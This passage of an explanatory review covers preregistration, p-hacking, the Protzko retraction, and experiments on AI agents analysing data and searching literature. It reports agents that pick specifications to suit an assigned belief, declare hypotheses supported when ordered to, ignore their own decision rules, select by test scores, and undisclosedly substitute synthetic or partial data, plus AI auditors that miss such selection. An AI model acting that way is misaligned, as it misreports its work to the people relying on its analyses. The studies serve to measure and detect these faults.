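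The contrast is starker in psychology. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the paper before the researchers have any results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis each paper tested and found that the data supported it in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of Registered Reports. These figures come from the review of earlier work in *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023).

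It is hard to say how much of that gap is due to less p-hacking. Whatever researchers do with their data, the journal's commitment to publish removes publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more easily. Reviewers can also change the design before the study begins. And researchers may choose the format when they already doubt the effect, for example when repeating a finding they think implausible. Parapsychology offers a partial check on this last explanation, since most scientists expect nearly all of its hypotheses to be false. The field used a prototype of Registered Reports long before mainstream psychology did, and those reports also contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles, as Wiseman and Watt (2026) note in *Study preregistration*.

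Van den Akker and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of preregistration by excluding Registered Reports. They paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 that were not preregistered, on related topics and from the same year. The preregistered studies had neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects. Two earlier comparisons had found a lower share of positive results among preregistered studies (48% against 66% in Toth and colleagues, 64% against 79% in Schäfer and Schwarz), but both included Registered Reports.

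Differences in sample size and counting method weaken this null result. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which detect more real effects and so would raise the share of positive results even if p-hacking fell. For these studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted the first result that matched each planned hypothesis, so planned hypotheses that went unreported were not counted. For the other studies, they counted every result except preliminary checks and openly exploratory tests.

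### Registration with and without a plan

Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking in 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They expressed each as a z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, so the usual 5% threshold is 1.96. If neither researchers nor journals favored significant results, results just above 1.96 should be about as common as results just below it. An excess just above the threshold suggests that researchers nudged some results over it or that journals rejected those that fell short, and the method cannot tell these apart.

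Registration by itself made no visible difference. Near the significance threshold, results in the 83 preregistered articles were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than results in the others, a difference easily explained by chance. A second method estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones among preregistered trials, and 1.67 times as likely among the rest.

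Of the 83 preregistered articles, 44 also had a pre-analysis plan. Compared with the 39 that had none, their share of results just over the significance threshold was about 10 percentage points lower, and their publication ratio was 1.38 instead of 2.09. This is the best evidence that a detailed plan matters, but it is fragile. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned the comparison and call it exploratory. The difference disappears at the 10% significance threshold. The most serious problem is that articles with a plan did no better near the 5% threshold than articles with no preregistration at all. Perhaps plans do help, and the economists who write them would otherwise have done worse than average. Or perhaps the 39 articles without plans are unusual, since their authors may have registered only because a journal required it. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that any benefit might not last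 if journals made plans compulsory.

A registration alone can be too vague to constrain researchers. If it lists only "health outcomes" rather than, say, the incidence of cardiac arrest, they can still choose among dozens of measures. About a third of the estimates in the preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration had not mentioned. Registration can also come after a trial has started. Brodeur and colleagues counted any trial registered before it ended as preregistered, and only 29 articles would have qualified if they had required registration before the trial began. But vagueness may not be the whole explanation, because registrations with specific outcomes did no better near the 5% threshold than vague ones.

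### How closely researchers keep to their plans

A plan helps readers only if the paper follows it or declares any changes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015 against their protocols or registry entries. They accepted a changed outcome as correct if the paper declared the change, so they were counting undeclared changes, which are close to drift.

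Even under that generous rule, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes not declared as new, more than five per trial. Switching outcomes does not always make the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier audits in which eight studies had checked whether switching favoured significant outcomes, and it did in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate, because they often could not see everything that the researchers had measured.

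The team sent the journal a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one, although all five journals officially endorse the reporting standard the team cited. The registry made the switches detectable, but detecting them took one to seven hours per trial, and most readers of the papers never learned the result.

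Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first articles to carry a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked something basic, most often the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans throughout, one disclosed every departure, and 24 had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose. These departures involved the analysis in 13 studies and the rules for excluding data in 12, and either kind can easily change a result.

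Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was ambiguous, but they counted every clear discrepancy, however small. In one study, the deviation was recruiting 81 children instead of the planned 80, which its authors properly disclosed. The figures therefore measure how well papers match their plans and are weak evidence of how many findings are wrong.

These researchers were also among the first to preregister, and later ones had more guidance. Yet the later audits that Maziarz cites in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* are not much more encouraging. In one by van den Akker and colleagues, about half of preregistered psychology studies left out at least one planned hypothesis. In another, of 300 papers, undisclosed deviations were frequent and the plans often lacked methodological detail.

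Even careful researchers cannot preregister a decision they do not know they will make. Maziarz describes a study by van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024), who watched medical researchers in the Netherlands run a preregistered trial. The researchers made some decisions without considering that there was an alternative.

### The Protzko retraction

The most embarrassing case came from leading advocates of preregistration. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024) reported that 16 newly discovered effects had replicated at a rate of 86%, far above what earlier projects had led psychologists to expect. They credited practices such as large samples, open methods and preregistration. Their co-authors included Nosek and Ebersole, who had written *The Preregistration Revolution*, and Nelson, who had written *False-Positive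 Psychology*. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director is Nosek, presented the paper in *the reforms are working* as an answer to those who thought low replicability was inherent in the subject.

The paper stated that its authors had preregistered all their analyses. In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) described finding two analysis plans in the project's public files. The 2018 plan described an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and the 2019 plan listed exploratory analyses that do not appear in the paper. The code for the main results appeared in the files about a year later.

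Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) showed in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project had begun with a different question. Its registered aim was to test for a "decline effect", the idea that investigating a phenomenon can itself make it weaker in later studies. This is a strange hypothesis, because it supposes that collecting or analysing data can change the thing under study. The data did not support it. The published paper never set out the hypothesis and put most of the null results in the supplement. Its subject was instead replicability, which it assessed with measures and analyses that the team had not registered.

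According to Hullman, Protzko and colleagues counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the expected direction, whether or not it agreed with the original study, and they included laboratories' replications of their own findings. A different reasonable definition could have given a different replication rate. With no plan to consult, readers could not tell whether the team had chosen this definition before or after seeing the results.

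*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months in which Jessica Hullman served as a reviewer. According to the retraction notice, which Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the paper misstated the hypotheses the study was designed to test, and the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind its title. The notice also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" and incomplete reporting. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disputed the other concerns.

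The new question was respectable, and probably more useful than the old one. If the paper had opened with the failed test of the decline effect and labelled the replication rate as exploratory, readers could have judged it accordingly. Preregistration let outsiders discover the substitution, but only after publication and only because a few of them read the files. Two reviewers had complained about missing information on the pilot studies, but the paper was still published with the false statement about preregistration.

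### When a deviation is justified

According to Maziarz's summary of *When and how to deviate from a preregistration*, Lakens (2024) argues that deviating from the plan can be permissible, and sometimes an improvement, when it makes the conclusion more valid. Researchers may have reason to deviate if the plan contains a mistake, something unforeseen disrupts the study, or the data violate an assumption of the planned test.

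Suppose the tutoring plan calls for comparing average scores, and a marking error turns out to have given forty pupils a zero. Keeping them in would make the estimate worse. But if the agent looks for marking errors only after a disappointing result, and stops looking once the result is significant, false positives become more likely even though every exclusion is correct. Deviating from the plan can therefore make the estimate more accurate but the test less severe, meaning that a false claim is more likely to pass it.

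Rubin (2025) objects, again in Maziarz's summary, that preregistration helps readers judge how severe a test was only if researchers may not deviate from the plan at all. That seems too strict if they report the result with and without the deviation. In one study in Claesen and colleagues' sample, the researchers excluded four participants who had clearly ignored the instructions, although their plan had not provided for this. They disclosed the exclusion and reported that including the four would not have changed any of the results, so the deviation did readers no harm. If the two analyses had disagreed, readers would at least have known that the finding depended on four people.

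### Many analysts, one data set

Even a plan that researchers follow exactly records only one analysis, and others might have been just as reasonable. Several projects have measured how much the choice of analysis matters by giving many teams the same data and question.

In the project of Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the resulting estimates were significantly negative, about a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The organizers catalogued the decisions that each team had made, but these explained only a small part of the variation. (Other researchers have since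 put the same question to AI agents.)

The organizers had also asked participants for their views on immigration before the analysis began, and Borjas and Breznau later compared those views with the results. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate a more positive effect of immigration on support for social programmes than teams that opposed it. The two groups had chosen different specifications. Because the views were not randomly assigned, something correlated with them, such as training in a particular discipline, could account for part of the pattern. But if a team's views shape which specification it thinks is best before it sees the data, preregistration would preserve that bias.

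Organizers of many-analyst projects, which give several analysts the same data and question, may have picked questions on which analysts were likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* avoided this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. For each study, at least five analysts tested one claim on the original data. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original paper.

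The size of the effect held up less well. Only 34% of the comparable new estimates came within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The share was 44% for experiments and 28% for observational studies, and analysts who rated themselves as experts came no closer than the others. The original effects averaged 0.73 and the reanalyses 0.49. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the reanalysts may have favoured ones that gave small effects. The estimates varied less than the red-card and immigration projects might suggest, but still too much for anyone to treat a single planned estimate as the answer that the data give.

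### Objections to preregistration

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In their view, a result is credible because a good theory explains it, and preregistering a plan does nothing to improve a weak theory. A strong enough theory would dictate which comparison to make, leaving researchers little flexibility to abuse.

Few theories in psychology come close to specifying how to treat outliers or which covariates to include, so in practice researchers still have flexibility in their analyses. Preregistration can also be useful without improving theories. Lakens sees its purpose as letting others judge whether a test could have shown the prediction to be false. Gelman concedes more to the critics. In a comment on Hullman's 2024 post, he compares preregistration to Bayesian inference, which can make good science better but cannot make bad science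 good. He thinks preregistration helps indirectly by making it harder to get impressive results from a sloppy study, which gives researchers less reason to run one.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the statistical argument for preregistration. They think reformers often rely on rules of thumb that haven't been derived from first principles. One such rule is that an analyst who uses the same data to choose a test and to run it cannot draw a valid inference. This is not true in general, because sequential tests and other methods can correct for data-dependent choices.

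This shows that a test can be valid without preregistration, but researchers may still need it in practice. Human researchers can seldom say what they would have done with other data, and a sequential test works only if the analyst sets its thresholds in advance and keeps to them. A dated plan lets others verify that the analyst did so.

Maziarz argues that preregistration would not end the replication crisis even if every plan fixed every decision and every researcher followed it exactly. Journals would still prefer results that differ from what they have already published, and results would still depend on small choices of design and analysis. Researchers who know their field can often guess which choices will produce something new, so they can write those choices into the plan, a practice Maziarz calls pre-hacking.

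Some of the methods are ordinary. A researcher who expects the largest effects among extreme cases can register a least-squares model, which gives outliers more weight than some alternatives do. A company can register a trial that admits only the patients most likely to benefit. A team testing an older antihistamine that causes dry mouth can choose a plain sugar pill as its placebo. If the placebo also caused dry mouth, more of the control group would believe they were getting the drug, which might shrink the difference between the groups.

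Whether this counts as hacking is debatable. Each study keeps its stated error rate, and Maziarz accepts that nobody has done anything wrong under a strict definition of p-hacking. The problem appears across a whole field. If 20 teams test a treatment that does nothing, we should expect one false positive. If the teams also choose designs to disagree with earlier papers, the literature will contain more conflicting results than chance alone would produce. A registry lets readers count the attempts, but the count does not correct for designs chosen for the answers they would give.

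Some of Maziarz's examples are better described as changes of question. A trial that admits only patients with a certain biomarker can correctly measure the drug's effect in those patients. It misleads only someone who wanted to know about all patients, just as the tutoring agent's result for girls would mislead a district that had asked about every pupil. Preregistration helps by making such a restriction public, but it does not ensure that the trial answers the question doctors needed answered.

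The many-analyst projects support Maziarz's premise that results depend on small choices. There is also some evidence for the incentive, since early replications of clinical trials contradict the original results more often than chance would predict. No one knows how often researchers tune their plans, and registries are poor evidence on this because a tuned plan can look exactly like one written in good faith.

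## Experiments on agents that analyse the same data

Borjas and Breznau could not tell whether researchers' views on immigration had caused their results to differ, because nobody can randomly assign opinions to human researchers. An experimenter can randomly assign an opinion to an agent with one paragraph of instructions. The agent's log also records the analyses it tried and dropped, which human teams seldom write down.

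### One paragraph of belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents data on four disputed questions: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short descriptions of a scientist for the agent to adopt. The personas disagreed about the direction of the effect for immigration and coffee, and about whether there was an effect for social media and gut bacteria. Twenty agents adopted each persona, for a total of 160 runs. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and no persona included a request for a particular result.

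Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, and it could see all its earlier results when it chose the next ten. After the last round, it picked one of the 100 specifications as its finding.

On immigration, the agents estimated how much the probability that someone supports government welfare provision changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents reported effects that were on average 0.020 higher than those of the anti-immigration agents. Among 42 human teams with a stated view, the gap was 0.028. The personas also disagreed in the expected way on the other three questions. The average z-statistics of the two sides differed by 5.7 among the agents and by 0.6 among the human teams, so a reader who went by p-values would have seen a far sharper conflict between the agents.

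Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that only chance could link them to welfare attitudes. The personas still disagreed by 0.008, less than on the real data. In any one shuffled file, some specifications give positive results and others negative ones by chance, and each side tended to report the kind that suited it.

The gap also persisted when every agent had to estimate the same thing, the effect of the foreign-born share of the population on a combined welfare score. With the estimand fixed, the belief could still affect the choice of sample, controls and statistical model. The main experiment used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, but OpenAI's Codex produced a similar gap.

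### How the gap opened

In round 1, opposing personas got nearly the same results on all four questions. The gap between their results grew from round 1 to round 10, which Miao and colleagues call exploration, and widened again when each agent picked its final specification, which they call selection. Both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

In a good example of exploration from the logs, two agents fitted nearly the same simple regression and got nearly the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that countries with more immigrants may differ in other ways. It planned to add country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time.

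The objection is sound, and a good statistician might have raised it with the first agent too. Across all the specifications the agents tried, country fixed effects made a positive estimate slightly less likely, so the pro-immigration agent was not choosing a method that generally favours its side. It kept looking because the result was unwelcome, while the other agent accepted the same result as its answer. The tutoring agent similarly began splitting the pupils into subgroups after it found no difference in scores.

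Other choices matched the beliefs more directly. An analyst can measure immigration as a stock, the share of residents born abroad, or as a flow, the movement of people over a period. Stock measures tended to give negative estimates and flow measures positive ones. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Stock and flow are different estimands, since a country can have many foreign-born residents and few new arrivals. An agent that switches between them has arguably changed the question, even if the wording stays the same.

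To see what the agents had to choose from, Miao and colleagues pooled the specifications from both sides and from a third, neutral persona. Of the 4,392 that passed a methodological review, 71% gave a negative estimate. That left more than 1,200 with a positive one, and an agent needed only one to report. (The pool also serves as the basis for the m-value, a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone might have run.)

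### When a stated belief changed little

Bertran and colleagues found that belief had much less effect. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three data sets: the red-card data, a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. They fixed the estimand for each data set and asked the agent whether its analysis supported a given hypothesis. They gave each agent one of five personas. One was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced that it was true. The other two were told to search for the analysis most favourable to the hypothesis, the second more forcefully than the first.

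The share of runs that declared support differed between the sceptical persona and the most forceful one by 34 percentage points in the voter survey and by 66 in the programming trial. Most of the shift came with the orders to search. The sceptical and convinced personas, which differed only in belief, had fairly similar shares. According to Miao and colleagues, Asher and colleagues (2026) also found that explicit pressure can make agents p-hack, while a slanted request alone has a modest effect.

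The difference between the two studies is unlikely to have come from their questions, judging by the results in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026). That study used the same immigration question and survey as Miao and colleagues, with 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex on newer models. In one condition, the prompt opened by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. For both agents, the average estimate went from −0.008 standard deviations without the belief to −0.007 with it. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Chance could easily produce changes of that size, although with 20 runs a moderate real effect could also go unnoticed.

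| Study | How the agent received the belief | Specifications per run | What the study compared | Effect of belief alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | A persona, with a reminder in every round | 100, in ten rounds | The one estimate each agent chose, between opposite beliefs | Gap of 0.020 on immigration |
| Bertran and colleagues | A persona that doubted or accepted the hypothesis | Up to the agent | Share of runs declaring support, and p-values | Modest |
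| Alizadeh and colleagues | One opening sentence | Up to the agent (on average 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex without the belief) | Average of all estimates in a run, with and without the belief | None detected |

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate that a run produced, which leaves out selection, one of the two ways belief affected the results of Miao and colleagues. They also compared a belief with no belief, which should produce a smaller difference than comparing opposite beliefs. Bertran and colleagues counted verdicts, and an estimate can shift a good deal without changing the verdict of "supported" or "not supported".

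Repeated revision probably matters too. If opposing agents start out almost identical and diverge only as they revise, an experiment that does not require repeated revision may end before they diverge much. The number of specifications cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Code fitted dozens per run in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment and still showed no shift.

The wording of the prompts may matter most. Miao and colleagues' personas combined a belief with instructions on how to act on it. The pro-immigration one, for instance, told the agent to approach empirical analysis from its perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. The task prompt then began every round with an instruction to "recall your perspective on this research question". Bertran and colleagues, by contrast, told their convinced persona to stay transparent about how strong the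 confirmation was. The reminders also make it harder to explain why the gap grew with each round. By round 10 the agents had seen more results, but they had also received the reminder ten times, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Running the ten rounds without reminders would show how much of the growth comes from planning in light of the data.

### Orders to find support

In a further condition, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex declared the hypothesis supported in only five runs, up from three.

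Claude Code had therefore complied mainly by drawing a different conclusion from similar regressions. A reader could catch this by comparing the conclusion with the full table of estimates, but not by reading the conclusion alone. Alizadeh, Mosleh and Gilardi (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that subtle framing can also nudge agents to search for confirming specifications.

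Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues trace the change in verdicts to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans said in advance which results would count as support, compared with only eight of 20 under the order to find support. But their counts suggest that writing a rule did little to stop the verdict from changing. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule declared support, whereas at least six of the eight under the order did. Only two of the 20 conclusions written under the order quoted a rule from the plan, so most of the agents that had written one seem to have ignored it. Even under the neutral prompt, Claude Code also fitted 2.6 times as many specifications as its plans implied.

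### Disagreement with no belief assigned

Agents also disagree when they all receive the same neutral instructions. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked whether six features of the market had changed. The term "nonstandard error" comes from research on human analysts and describes how much an estimate varies between analysts rather than between samples.

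One of the six questions was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell by nearly 5% a year. Both answers are correct, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. Within each group the agents agreed almost exactly, so nearly all the disagreement came from how they defined "volume". The instructions defined the quoted spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices. All 150 agents found that it declined, and their estimates were similar.

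Much of the variation was between models. 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family of statistics to measure how efficient the market was, and every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used another. Running the same model many times can therefore give false reassurance. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the task with 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them counted shares. Someone who had used only Codex would have seen nearly all the agents agree and might not have noticed that the question could be read another way.

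Gao and Xiao also let the Claude agents revise their work. After written reviews from other AI agents, 42% changed a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed about the same. The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports, which differed in how they measured volume. Of the 90 agents that had started with dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had started with shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, since neither group had an analytical reason to switch. Most of the agents ended up answering a different question from the one they had first chosen, even though the data had not changed.

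Some selection is built into the software. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a method on training data, compare versions on validation data, and use the test data once, for the final score. Choosing a version by its test score is the field's equivalent of p-hacking.

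Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah took five completed experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and had each system choose the best one to report. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before, but both systems favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when the training or validation scores were weak. The bias came from a selection step that had access to the test results, not from an assigned belief.

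The two systems sometimes changed the task as well. In two of 20 runs on data with deliberately mislabelled examples, Agent Laboratory either evaluated its method on only part of the data supplied or made up a synthetic data set, and neither run's paper disclosed this. The reason logged for using synthetic data was faster training or prototyping. This is drift, but the reason was convenience, with no sign that the system preferred a particular conclusion. The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

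### What a reader of the report can detect

In the persona experiment, one agent repaired faults in the statistical inference of each final analysis, and an AI reviewer then judged the result. The reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the gaps between personas that Miao and colleagues report come only from analyses that passed. They also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review a sample of 40 analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 (78%) passed by majority vote. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas on any of the four questions.

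The reviewers read a summary of one specification and judged whether a competent researcher could defend it, even if they would have chosen another. Usually someone could. They did not see the other 99 specifications or the belief that had guided the choice among them, so they did not necessarily miss anything they could have seen. A district official who received such a report with a reviewer's approval would learn that the method was reasonable, but not whether the agent had picked it because of the answer it gave. The approval is uncertain evidence even of that reasonableness, because the human reviewers often disagreed with each other and the AI reviewer matched the majority on only 28 of the 40.

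The task format also hid the selection. Each agent had to submit exactly one headline result, so it could not report that most of its specifications gave estimates in the opposite direction. A report of all 100 estimates would have shown readers roughly how unusual the chosen one was.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much access to logs and code helps an AI auditor identify papers with methodological faults, such as selection on test scores. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

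The auditor used by Bertran and colleagues read the full transcript of every run. It rejected between 21% and 23% of runs by the sceptical, neutral and convinced personas, and more than half of those by the two personas ordered to search. These rejections narrowed the differences in support rates but did not remove them, because over 40% of runs by the personas ordered to search still passed. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analyst models. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other models. Sonnet may have done better work, but an auditor may also be lenient towards its own style of analysis. Miao and colleagues guarded against this by using a reviewer from a different company.

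### What fixed data and assigned beliefs leave out

Experiments with assigned personas show that instructions can steer an agent, and the logs show how. These experiments don't show which way an agent would lean without an assigned belief. That lean would be hard to recognize in most of these data sets, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare. Shuffled data avoid this problem, since the right answer is known to be "no effect". If neutral agents consistently leaned the same way across many shuffled files, that would be good evidence that they have a bias of their own.

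A fixed question also leaves little room for drift. Every agent in these studies of belief received a data set and a question to answer with it. Bertran and colleagues also treated a wrong estimand as grounds for rejecting a run. This makes sense in a study of why analysts disagree about one quantity, but an agent that drifted from test scores to attendance would have had its run rejected and left out of the results for approved analyses. Such drift does occur when agents have more freedom. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents try to rediscover published findings through their own experiments, lists "goal deviation" as a type of failure in which an agent plans to answer a different or tangential question.

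The runs were also short. An analysis took about 15 minutes in the persona experiment, and Bertran and colleagues stopped their agents after an hour at most. No agent could collect more observations after a disappointing result. The agents in the persona experiment had to complete all ten rounds whatever they found, whereas the tutoring agent stopped as soon as it had a result it could write up.

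## Experiments on how early or planted evidence steers a literature search

The agents in the data analysis experiments all received the same data, but a deep research agent chooses its own by deciding which documents to read. Suppose the school district asks one whether tutoring raises test scores, and the first page it opens is a favourable report from a tutoring charity. Its next query uses the charity's name for its tutoring scheme, so the results include several pages by the charity's partners. The agent opens three of them, finds that they agree, and starts to write. Every citation in its report may be accurate, but the agent has read a biased sample of the available documents, and a reader who checks the citations one by one will not notice the bias.

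### How the first results shape the rest

Agents often settle on one line of search before comparing the alternatives. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted failed searches by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. In about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, that stage was the choice of a search direction. On GAIA, another test, the share was about 6%. The difference is probably because more directions look plausible at the start of a BrowseComp question. When five runs began from the same BrowseComp question, the overlap between their queries (where 1 means identical) fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. On GAIA it stayed above 0.54.

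Those figures describe logs, so a poor early choice may be a symptom of a hard question rather than the cause of the failure. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran an experiment in which only the order of the results changed. They wrote small collections of fictional documents and asked ten models questions such as who directed a certain symposium in 2003. The first search returned one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one irrelevant document. In nine of the models, putting the wrong document first raised the share of runs that gave the wrong answer by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. (Missing responses left the result for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, unclear.)

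When the models instead received all the evidence in full, its order made no detectable difference in nine of the ten. The comparison is not exact, because the searching agents could make only three tool calls and saw a nine-word preview of each document before deciding what to open.

The models went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs in which it also opened the correct document and in 43% of the runs in which it did not, so more reading would probably have helped it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

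A user can steer an agent's search, as a search engine can. When the user named a wrong candidate and asked the agent to check, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and its searches found evidence against the user's guess 41 points less often. In the 66 runs where it opened such evidence, it never gave the user's answer. Part of the effect may be due to the search tool, which matched words, so a query containing the wrong name tended to return documents about that person. Three Claude models, including Opus 5, showed no detectable effect.

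Xiao and Yu also started some agents with a history of ten steps along a dead end. Qwen3-Next then moved to a productive line of search in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long history of irrelevant searches. Seven other models showed the same effect, with smaller drops of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

### Comparing what the agent read with what it could have read

To measure the bias in a search, one needs something to compare it with. Xiao and colleagues, a different team, use a candidate pool, a list of N documents that the evaluators fix before the search begins. Each document i has a score Yᵢ between −1 (it counts fully against the claim under investigation) and +1 (it fully supports the claim). The pool's average evidence direction is

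θ* = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N.

The evaluators compare θ* with the average score of the documents the agent read. They also run the agent twice on the same pool, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents first. The gap between the two estimates is the order sensitivity, which would be zero if the order of the results did not matter.

θ* describes the pool and may differ from the truth. With equal weights, ten thin blog posts outweigh one good trial, although evaluators can assign other weights beforehand.

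Suppose the pool for the district's question holds four studies. Study A supports the claim that tutoring raises scores (+1), and B, C and D count against it (−1 each), so the average score θ* is −0.5. The agent reads one study. The search tool ranks A first, which gives the agent a 70% chance of opening A and a 10% chance of opening each of the others. Over many runs, the average score of what it reads is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, which favours tutoring even though three of the four studies count against it.

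Xiao and colleagues correct for this with a method they call CESS. It starts from a prediction of every document's score, made before the search from features such as those visible in a listing. It then adjusts the average prediction using the documents that the agent opened:

θ̂ = m̄ + (1/K) Σₜ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N pₜ sₜ)

Here m̄ is the average predicted score over the whole pool, and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For the document opened in round t, Yₜ is its actual score, mₜ its predicted score, and pₜ the probability that the agent would open it at that point. The probability that the search would continue as far as round t is sₜ. Dividing by pₜ and sₜ gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to reach. Pollsters similarly give extra weight to respondents from groups that seldom answer the phone.

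In the example, N is 4, K is 1 and s is 1. If the agent knows nothing about the studies beforehand, every predicted score is 0. An agent that opens A gets an estimate of 1/(4 × 0.7), or about 0.36. One that opens B, C or D gets −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5. The average over many runs is 0.7 × 0.36 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.5, which equals θ*.

But the district has only one run, and both possible estimates are poor, since one has the wrong sign and the other falls outside the scale. Xiao and colleagues therefore pull the estimate back towards the prediction. In their test on a public agent, they first limited it to the range from −1 to 1 and then moved it halfway to m̄. In the example this gives 0.18 or −0.5, with an average error of 0.48. The raw correction and the score of the study read both have an average error of 1.2. However, ignoring the search and guessing 0 would give an error of 0.5, which is almost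 as good as the adjusted estimate.

### How well the correction works

The real test gave similar results. Xiao and colleagues replaced the search tool of Open Deep Research, a public agent, with one that drew from a fixed set of documents and recorded the probability of each choice. The agent investigated 36 debatable claims three times under each ranking, for 216 runs. After two documents, the average score of what the agent had read differed from θ* by 0.573 on average. CESS reduced that error by 60.1%, to 0.229, and order sensitivity by 87.2%, from 0.585 to 0.075. The prediction alone had an error of 0.240 and no order sensitivity, since it did not use the search. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from predicting the scores of unread documents.

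Early evidence also changed the agent's queries in these runs. Each pair of runs began with the same query and differed only in how the tool ranked the documents. By the fourth round, the two runs had issued different queries in 63.9% of pairs.

CESS helped less on 200 questions from medical reviews, where it cut the error by 9.2% and order sensitivity by 39.4%. Here the prediction alone did worse than the plain average of the documents read, so the gain over both came from combining the two.

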